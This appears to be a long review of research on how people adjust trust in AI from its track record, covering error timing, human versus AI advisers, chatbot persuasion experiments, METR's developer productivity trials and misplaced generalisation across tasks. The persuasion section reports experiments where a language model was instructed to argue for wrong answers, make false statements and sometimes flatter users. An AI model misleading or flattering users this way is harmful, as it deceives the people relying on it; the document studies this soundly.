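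Earlier robot studies reviewed by Freel and colleagues had conflicting results on whether early or late mistakes do more harm. In Lee and See's account, a bad start has a lasting effect, so early mistakes should do more. The timing of the ratings may explain part of the conflict. Participants who saw the mistake last rated the AI immediately afterwards, so it had no chance to regain their trust. In the social media scenario, one person who saw the mistake first described going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". If participants had rated the AI after another 14 correct answers, the groups might have differed little.

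Whether a record should show the order of results depends on what the order reveals. If a classifier is equally likely to err on every image, a mistake on the fourteenth is no more informative than a mistake on the first. A plain count then helps users by leaving out a detail that would mislead them. Freel and colleagues worry that a company could exploit users' sensitivity to order by arranging for sessions to end with good results, although they didn't test such a design. They suggest that any end-of-session summary should reflect the session's full history.

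When a system or its surroundings change, the order of its results matters. Kim and Park (2024), in *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making*, had 157 people forecast a share price over 30 rounds, with advice in each round. For some, the price jumped in the seventeenth round and stayed at its new level, while others saw a single outlier. People gave the advice less weight after the lasting change, but the outlier barely changed how much weight they gave it. They seem to have distinguished an isolated surprise from a lasting change, a difference that a single accuracy figure for all 30 rounds would have hidden.

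Severity is different, because users have good reason to care how much harm an error does, and a count that treats a false alarm about a cruise ship like one about a trivial object leaves that out. The difficulty of the task may also matter. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a 2026 paper, cites work by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than when it failed on tasks described as difficult or impossible. Failure on an easy task can be a good reason to suspect that a system is unreliable in ways its users can't foresee. A record that sorts errors by severity and difficulty would let people judge the errors for themselves.

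### Whether people punish machines more

The soldier-detection researchers' "perfect automation schema" predicts that people expect more from a machine than from a person and lose more trust in it after an error. Recent experiments offer some support for the higher expectations but very little for the greater loss of trust.

Rieger and colleagues gave people a simulated X-ray task with advice from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included errors, then was perfect again. Trust fell and recovered as usual, to a similar degree for all three advisers. But people trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice.

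That ranking helps reconcile the new results with the old ones. The human aid at Fort Sill was a novice who had previously taken part in the study, and students expected far fewer errors from the program than from that person. Had the researchers offered a trained military observer instead, students might have ranked the program below the observer. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title phrase for the newer pattern, in which trust in AI stays below trust in human experts throughout but drops and recovers in the same way.

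Three online experiments from 2022 had produced similar results in different tasks. Participants assessed loan applications, X-ray images or containers of chemicals with advice from an AI, a conventional decision program or an experienced colleague. For half of the participants, the seventh of ten recommendations was obviously wrong. The error generally lowered trust, but no more for the machines than for the colleague. Participants trusted the colleague most in all three tasks. On the X-ray task, average trust was 83 out of 100 for the colleague and 66 for the AI.

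Participants also underrated the advice they had just seen. On the X-ray task, they estimated its reliability at 77% on average, although they had read that it was over 90% reliable and had seen it give at least nine good recommendations out of ten. When they imagined being assessed themselves, however, their preference reversed and they generally favoured a machine. The researchers suspect that people expect a machine to be more consistent and less biased.

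These experiments don't fully test the schema. Everyone in the 2022 experiments read that their adviser, whichever kind it was, was over 90% reliable. This may have removed the difference in expectations that is supposed to make a machine's errors more damaging. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong advice exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. Some of those excluded may have been the people who trusted the machine most.

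Kim and Park report that people lost more trust in a human expert than in an AI, the opposite of what the schema predicts. Participants received identical advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. After the lasting change in price, the weight they gave the expert's advice fell from 0.475 to 0.324, while the weight they gave the AI's fell from 0.463 to 0.397.

The statistical support for that difference is weak. The published regression has no term for a general change after the break, so its coefficient of −0.151 measures only the fall in the expert group. The difference between the two falls is 0.086, or about 1.3 standard errors by a rough calculation from the published figures, which is well within what chance could produce. It is safer to conclude that people did not punish the AI more than the expert, and may have punished it less.

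A label can also make people prefer the machine. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants learned that an algorithm and a human were equally accurate, and 66% of those who had to hand over the decision entirely chose the algorithm. Participants also tended to follow the algorithm's recommendations more closely than the human's, though the two were almost always identical. The difference from the X-ray experiments may again depend on who the human was, since people more readily prefer an algorithm to an ordinary person than to an experienced colleague.

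## Chatbots with a record of good or bad advice

In the experiments on severity and streaks, people always learned which of an AI's answers were right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a contract may never learn whether the answer was right, and a chatbot can argue for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Cameron Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to a chatbot's past accuracy under these conditions. Participants relied less over time on a chatbot that kept giving wrong answers, but only if the researchers told them the right answers.

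### Four conversations, then a fifth

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", usually a language model, and could change their answer after each conversation. Conversations lasted little more than a minute on average and contained about six messages. The instructions included a warning that the advisor might not always be correct.

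The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and let it make false statements. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers measured reliance by how often participants switched to the model's answer.

| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Participant's view of the last question | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, right half the time | Switched, never right |
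|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Sure, and correct | 67% | n/a | 21% |
| 3 | No | Sure, and correct | 38% | n/a | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | Sure, correct or not | 90% | 55% | n/a |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | Sure, correct or not | 51% | 45% | n/a |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They switched significantly more often for the model that had always been right than for the one that had never been right. The switching rate for the model that had been right half the time fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others (*p* = .086 and .081). Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who received no feedback, and the differences disappeared.

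The researchers ran those two experiments at different times, so in Experiment 3 they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. They also made persuasion harder by making the last question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model always had to argue for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants switched answers after a perfect record and 21% after four failures (*p* < .001).

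Without feedback, the never-right model did slightly better than the always-right one, 48% against 38%, but chance could easily produce that difference (*p* = .351). By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the data are consistent with anything from a 30-point advantage for the never-right model to a 10-point advantage for the always-right one, so they don't show that people preferred the never-right model. The evidence that feedback changed the effect of the record is much stronger (*p* < .001).

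Everyone who switched gave up a correct answer, so the 67% figure does not show well-placed trust. These participants had a sensible reason to listen, because the chatbot had just been right four times, including twice when they had confidently disagreed with it. But its good record made its fifth argument, which was false, more persuasive.

### Trust that starts high

Most people followed the chatbot from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 1, participants who disagreed with the always-right model sided with it 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. That rate fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right model and from 56% to 35% for the never-right model. In Experiment 2, where participants received no feedback, reliance did not change systematically in any group.

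Experiment 4 included a planned test of whether a perfect record raises trust above its starting level. The AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% in the last, which is not a significant rise (*p* = .217). But this comparison was biased against finding a rise, because the AI usually argued for the truth in the first conversation and did so only half the time in the last. Among conversations with the same share of true answers, the AI's win rate rose from 74% to 90% (*p* = .041), though a different method of adjusting for truth gave a weaker result (*p* = .098). A good record probably raises trust a little, but trust has little room to rise.

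High expectations are enough to explain why failures changed reliance more than successes did. Suppose a user expects the chatbot to be right 90% of the time, as if they had already seen it answer ten questions and get nine right. By Bayes' rule, four more right answers raise the estimate to 13/14, or 93%, while four wrong ones lower it to 9/14, or 64%. The failures change the estimate by 26 points and the successes by only 3, even though the user gives every answer the same weight.

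In Experiment 1, the chatbot still changed the minds of 61% of participants after giving four wrong answers in a row. Their average confidence in their own answer was only 21%, and the researchers estimate that people that unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. The 61% rate was still significantly higher than that. In Experiment 3, where participants were sure of their answer, 21% followed the chatbot that had always been wrong, which was not significantly more than expected by chance.

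### Resisting a false claim without doubting its source

People who received no feedback could still detect some of the chatbot's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the chatbot won 81% of disagreements when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Participants in Experiment 2 also thought the always-right chatbot was wrong less often than the never-right one was (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). But these impressions did not affect how often they followed the chatbot's advice in the fifth conversation.

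Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to keep it when an adviser disagrees, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, they would treat each false claim as a separate disagreement rather than as part of the adviser's track record.

Detecting errors also depends on already having a firm opinion. Across the four experiments, participants who were 50% confident were almost as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. At 90% confidence, true arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People mostly consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest. Participants' confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

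Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at resisting the chatbot's arguments about it. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly better. The chatbot's odds of winning a disagreement were about two and a half times as high when its first message contained flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

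People learned from feedback that the chatbot was wrong, but not why. In Experiment 1, people whose chatbot was never right rated the possibility that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) almost the same as the possibility that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). A user who mistakes deliberate deception for error may try to give the chatbot better instructions when they should stop using it.

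### Hints and human advisers

To separate the effect of the record from the effect of the conversation, the researchers gave about half the participants in Experiment 3 a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons, instead of a conversation. Hints changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for conversations. When participants received feedback, the record mattered for hints too, as 25% followed a hint after four good ones and 6% did after four bad ones. Without feedback, 19% followed a hint after four good ones and 16% did after four bad ones.

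People can therefore learn from a record without any rapport with the adviser. The planned test found no significant difference between the record's effects on hints and on conversations (*p* = .566). The gap was 46 points in conversation and only 19 with hints, but the test compares odds, which a good record multiplied by roughly eight in conversation and five with hints. The record's effect on changes in confidence was larger in conversation, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = .049). The results leave open whether a chatbot's record matters more when people talk to it.

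Experiment 4 compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. The 263 people receiving advice were adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Across the five conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Both figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, people who initially disagreed with their adviser ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

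A good record also helped AI advisers more than human ones. In the last conversation, 90% of participants switched to the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for an AI that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference.

This result concerns what advisers wrote more than what people think of machines. Herold and colleagues changed only the label on a record, whereas Jones and colleagues called both kinds of adviser "an advisor" and let them write their own arguments. Nearly everyone with an AI adviser recognised it as an AI, but those with a human adviser were about evenly split on whether it was a human or an AI. The AI's messages were about four times as long. Even when the researchers assigned them the right answer, human advisers made false statements, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy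 gravity", in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

People have less reason to trust an adviser's next answer if the last one was right for a bad reason. Participants gave similar estimates of how often always-right humans and always-right AIs had made errors, but a good record raised reliability ratings only for the AI. The human advisers were untrained strangers who had to defend whichever answer they were given, so the gap between 83% and 65% might not hold if the human adviser were a physics teacher.

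### Hard questions and a chatbot told to mislead

Participants had little chance of checking the advice themselves. The researchers had picked questions that people do badly on, and students answered only 49% correctly before the conversations, no better than guessing. People who ask about subjects they know would probably catch more errors, even without feedback.

The chatbot's errors were also unusual. When the model argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations, because it had instructions to win. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake might hedge, or correct itself when the user objects. GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model used in the first three experiments, occasionally did so despite its instructions. But a chatbot that makes a mistake without such instructions may be just as fluent. The experiments can't show whether hedging and self-correction matter more than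 fluency.

Each record covered only four short conversations in one sitting, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. People who use a chatbot for months, with something at stake, may find its weaknesses in other ways. Participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one American university. Older adults took part only in Experiment 4, which had no group without feedback, so the evidence that a record has no effect when outcomes are hidden comes entirely from students.

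These limits make the percentages a poor forecast of how often people follow bad advice in daily life. They matter less for Experiment 3's comparison between people with and without feedback, because both groups came from the same student population, answered the same kinds of questions and talked to the same model.

The design may have hidden a clue that people normally use, which is how often a chatbot agrees with them. Every chatbot agreed with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, whatever its accuracy, so participants could not use agreement to tell the best chatbots from the worst.

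### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

How much agreement reveals depends on the user's own accuracy. Suppose a user is right with probability *u* on two-option questions, a model is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

*up* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *u*) + (2*u* − 1)*p*.

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%, so agreement is weak evidence of which model is better. A user who is right half the time will agree with any model on 50% of questions. A user who is right less than half the time will agree more often with less accurate models.

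In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people use this clue. Their participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, as in the study by Yin and colleagues, and never learned whether any prediction was right. On each of the first 20 cases, most people in a pilot study had made the same prediction with high confidence. Three models, all 70% accurate on these cases, matched the majority's prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All 301 participants then saw identical predictions on ten harder cases.

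People who had seen the most agreement followed the model significantly more often on the harder cases than those who had seen the least. The difference in the switch fraction was about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate, although all three models were equally accurate. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. They relied more on the 80% model, and past agreement no longer had a detectable effect on its own. People who had often disagreed with the accurate model relied on it slightly more than those who had usually agreed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lu and Yin suggest that those who had often disagreed came to doubt themselves. Such doubt would be reasonable, because someone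 who agreed with an 80% accurate model on half the cases must have been right on between 30% and 70% of them, while someone who agreed on 80% must have been right on at least 60%.

A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced reliance among people who mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, but made no clear difference among those who mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about. This may be because people treat a confident disagreement as an obvious mistake by the model, and look for evidence of its skill only if it seems free of such mistakes. The finding is tentative because the researchers excluded about a quarter of the 402 participants, based on how often they had agreed with the model, to make the groups comparable. This weakens the benefit of random assignment.

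Judging an aid by agreement has a drawback even for accurate users. In the earlier photograph example, the aid that shared the user's errors disagreed with the user least often, but it could also correct the fewest of those errors. A user with no information about outcomes would probably trust it more than an equally accurate aid that erred on different photographs. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct those biases.

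### When the result comes late

Feedback may also arrive after so many decisions that people can't tell which one caused the result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play six rounds of a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI advised them on defence and another on attack.

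Scores depended most on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend launching several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less. After a bad game, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack, against the attack adviser's usual advice. They were much less likely to do this after a good game (*p* = .007 for the difference).

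Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy and, with it, the wrong adviser. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred blame from what players changed. A player who held back attacking aircraft may have wanted more in reserve to protect the carrier. The sample is also small, and the statistical model doesn't account for differences between players. Players could see the score during the game, so they probably struggled less with waiting for a result than with tracing it to one of many linked decisions. An overall record of wins and losses would not solve that problem, because it covers both advisers together.

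### Developers who thought AI saved them time

Professionals can see every result of their work and still misjudge how much a tool helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 software developers to work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for nearly every task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

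| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Weeks of experience barely changed their opinion, and afterwards they believed they had needed 80. The measured time was equivalent to 119 minutes, with a range of uncertainty from 102 to 139.

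The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also had evidence of the AI's errors, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and most reported making major changes to its code. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. A record of an AI's right and wrong answers doesn't supply that comparison, so a user can know a tool's error rate and still misjudge how much it helps.

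With AI, the developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, though the researchers found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

The trial tested conditions that were hard for AI. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average, and the developers knew them very well. Becker, Rush and colleagues caution that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might save time even on projects like those in the trial.

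Models have improved a great deal since then, but the same experiment has become harder to run. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among ten developers from the first trial (with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change.

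METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too small. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where developers expected AI to help most. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put others off. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but its data provide only weak evidence of how much.

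METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large improvement between models, but the design can't show how much time either model saves over working without AI.

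People's own estimates are much higher than the measured gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents typically put it at between 1.4 and 2 times as much. The two measures can differ because doing a task faster adds little value if the task was hardly worth doing. METR notes that the developers in its first trial had misjudged their time savings by about 40 percentage points, and it doubts the most extreme answers. Of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, two had published work that METR could inspect, and it judged both claims exaggerated.

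METR's employees reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group in the survey. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that its staff knew how much developers had previously overestimated their gains, and so lowered their own estimates towards the truth. They may instead have lowered them too far, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

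## From success on one task to trust on another

A track record covers the tasks a system was tested on, but users also apply it to tasks they think are similar. A chatbot that has corrected fifty letters without a mistake has earned trust as a proofreader, but its user may also let it plan a journey or check a contract. That further trust could be misplaced even if the proofreading record is accurate.

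### Predicting one answer from another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of it on another. Survey respondents read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey never named a model. Its 16,347 questions came from two standard sets of tests for language models, which cover 79 tasks, from law and mathematics to reasoning puzzles.

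Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and showed respondents more of those. The researchers collected 18,972 examples in all. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time, so people's reactions follow a pattern. A wrong answer in chemistry made people doubt the model on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom didn't change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. BERT predicted that people revise their expectations after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

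These habits can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. The user correctly sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic, gives it only those ten questions and gets ten right answers. The user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics, gives it all thirty questions and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user was better off with the weaker model.

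Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models on 500 pairs of questions, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe. If *b* is the believed chance that the model is right, a pair earns *b* points when the model is right and α × (1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible total. A larger α gives mistakes more weight. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table shows four of the eight models.

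| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence. In their examples, Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not identify the scenario in which someone did something clearly wrong.

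The result for high-stakes mistakes is weaker than it sounds. All eight scores at the 99% threshold lie between 0.379 and 0.392, a narrow spread for 500 pairs. At that threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong, and getting fewer wrong barely improves it. GPT-4's mistakes may have been slightly harder to foresee, but the scores don't show that relying on GPT-4 did more harm.

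All eight models are now outdated. The survey of people's expectations may stay relevant longer, although Vafa and colleagues note that these expectations could change as people learn what language models can do. Repeating the comparison with 2026 models would show whether people's expectations have kept up with the models' abilities.

### Exam results that mean less for a model

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why an exam that is good evidence of a person's understanding can be poor evidence of a model's. People misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions can expose the mistake. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person would and still answer those questions correctly.

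The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they still failed on 40% of requests to write an example of it and 40% of requests to edit one. They also misjudged, just over a quarter of the time, whether an example fitted the concept, while guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

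The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Anyone who has taught game theory will have met students who can't, so the contrast with people is probably less sharp than the paper implies. These models are also out of date, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting point is that a score on one task doesn't guarantee similar performance on the different tasks that users care about. Mancoridis and colleagues do accept that a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam.

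### Judging AI by what people find hard

People also tend to assume that the same tasks are difficult for an AI as for them. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this human projection. The assumption works well for judging other people. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak can learn a lot from one answer.

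| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 75% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% |

Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, while success counts for more when the task is hard. But if an AI's errors are unrelated to how hard people find a task, the task's difficulty should not affect what the teacher concludes from a success or a failure.

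Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, but it failed on roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

In the first experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. On average, people expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easiest and too pessimistic for the hardest. Participants then saw one more result and revised their prediction for a hard problem. In the published regressions, a success on a hard problem raised their expectations of ChatGPT by roughly 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about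 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

Participants reasonably began by assuming that ChatGPT would struggle with the problems humans find hard, since they had no way to know that its errors followed no such pattern. That assumption does more damage if people keep relying on it after seeing plenty of results. To test whether they do, a second experiment let 117 people assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and see whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should solve ten more problems of each type.

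| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 |

The researchers introduced the AI to half the participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. In this group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% chose the best split. Among the other participants, who read about a "black box", 15% gave the AI everything and 73% chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory implies that people who completely project human difficulty onto the AI will end up using it for everything or nothing. Most participants did neither, so they had learned something from the 60 results.

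The evidence that the black box improves decisions is weaker than the evidence that it reduces overuse. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also led participants to give everything to Morgan more often, but it did not lead more of them to choose the best split. The researchers suspected that participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems in the second sample as grade-school or high-school level.

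Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and is usually right. Some of these answers were more sensible than others. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Parents who saw the less sensible answers lost more trust, and 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it. The requests for a link are better evidence, because the difference in use amounts to only about nine people.

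ChatGPT 3.5 is also outdated, and how closely an AI's errors follow human difficulty may change with newer models. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports a newer experiment in which the AI made errors on either easy or hard tasks. People used the AI less when they saw more errors. The paper suggests that people's reactions to uneven performance depend on whether it matches their expectations and how clearly they can see where the AI is good and bad. A user might cope well with strange weaknesses that are easy to spot. This is still a proposal, because the experiment varied whether the performance matched expectations but probably not how easy the pattern was to see.

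### Expectations that follow the user to the next task

A chatbot's performance on one task can affect how people approach the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked the grammar of sentences, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order. On each of ten trials per task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

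The study recorded real people's choices and beliefs, but the AI was simulated. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They ranked the tasks this way to reflect which ones language models do worse on, but the percentages don't measure any model's accuracy. The grammar rate is worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time because each sentence was either correct or incorrect.

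Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 by a simpler calculation. Some of this could reflect personality, since people who generally trusted automation gave higher first estimates on every task. But when the analysis left out people's stated beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted their first estimate for the next. Because the order was random, this is good evidence that people's experience on one task affected what they expected on the next.

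Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which is too strict. A system that does one job well may be well made in general, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task. Carrying over a third of a belief may be sensible for some pairs of tasks, but it becomes a problem when the user doesn't know which pairs those are.

Participants were also slow to learn within each task. After the *t*-th answer, Bayes' rule moves a belief by

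(result − current belief) / (*n*₀ + *t*),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n*₀ is the number of past answers that the person's initial belief is worth. The researchers estimated *n*₀ by asking people how they would react to an imagined right or wrong answer. Someone who starts at 70% with an *n*₀ of 9, and then sees an error, should lower their estimate by 0.70 / 10, or 7 points. Participants moved about half as far as the formula implied. The main analysis covered fewer than half of the 7,200 trials, partly because many answers to the imagined cases were unusable, but broader versions gave similar results. Careless answers to those questions could also make people look slower to learn than they were.

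People's beliefs about the AI affected whether they used it. A belief score 10 points higher raised the odds of handing a decision to the AI by about 21%, while a self-confidence score 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues call belief the main driver, but the estimates are uncertain enough that belief and self-confidence may matter equally.

Trust can vary by task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks. They trusted it least when it drafted emails, which was also when they most wanted to approve its actions. They trusted it most when it made recommendations, which they could ignore. The students seem to have reacted to how a mistake would affect them, so the result is compatible with carry-over. Someone can worry more about an email than a recommendation and still become more optimistic about both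 after the agent does well.

### Ability and intention

People use a system's past behaviour to judge more than how often it will succeed. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked 400 people to work with a simulated drone. Its first job was to photograph targets, and in each of five rounds participants could let it choose between two locations or give up points to steer it themselves. Capable drones always succeeded in clear weather and usually in a thunderstorm, while weak ones succeeded two times in three in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Some drones also took risks to reach more targets, while others avoided risk.

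Participants noticed both qualities. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones at 0.52 for ability and the weak ones at 0.29. They rated the risk-takers at 0.66 for taking risks and the cautious ones at 0.42.

Participants then judged the drone on two new jobs without seeing any results. Mapping needed the same skill as searching but involved no choice between safe and risky locations. Fighting fires needed a different skill but involved that choice again. Among participants who knew their partner was a robot, ratings of ability changed less from searching to mapping (0.14) than to fire-fighting (0.17). Ratings of risk-taking changed less from searching to fire-fighting (0.16) than to mapping (0.22). Each judgement therefore carried over more to the job where it was more relevant, although the differences are small.

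Both judgements affected whether people let the drone decide. When people thought the drone favoured risky options, those who shared that preference handed over control more often, and cautious people did so less often. Neither group could learn from a count of past successes whether the drone's preferences matched their own. Lee and See would call that information about purpose, and it matters more when a system chooses its own actions than when it labels photographs.

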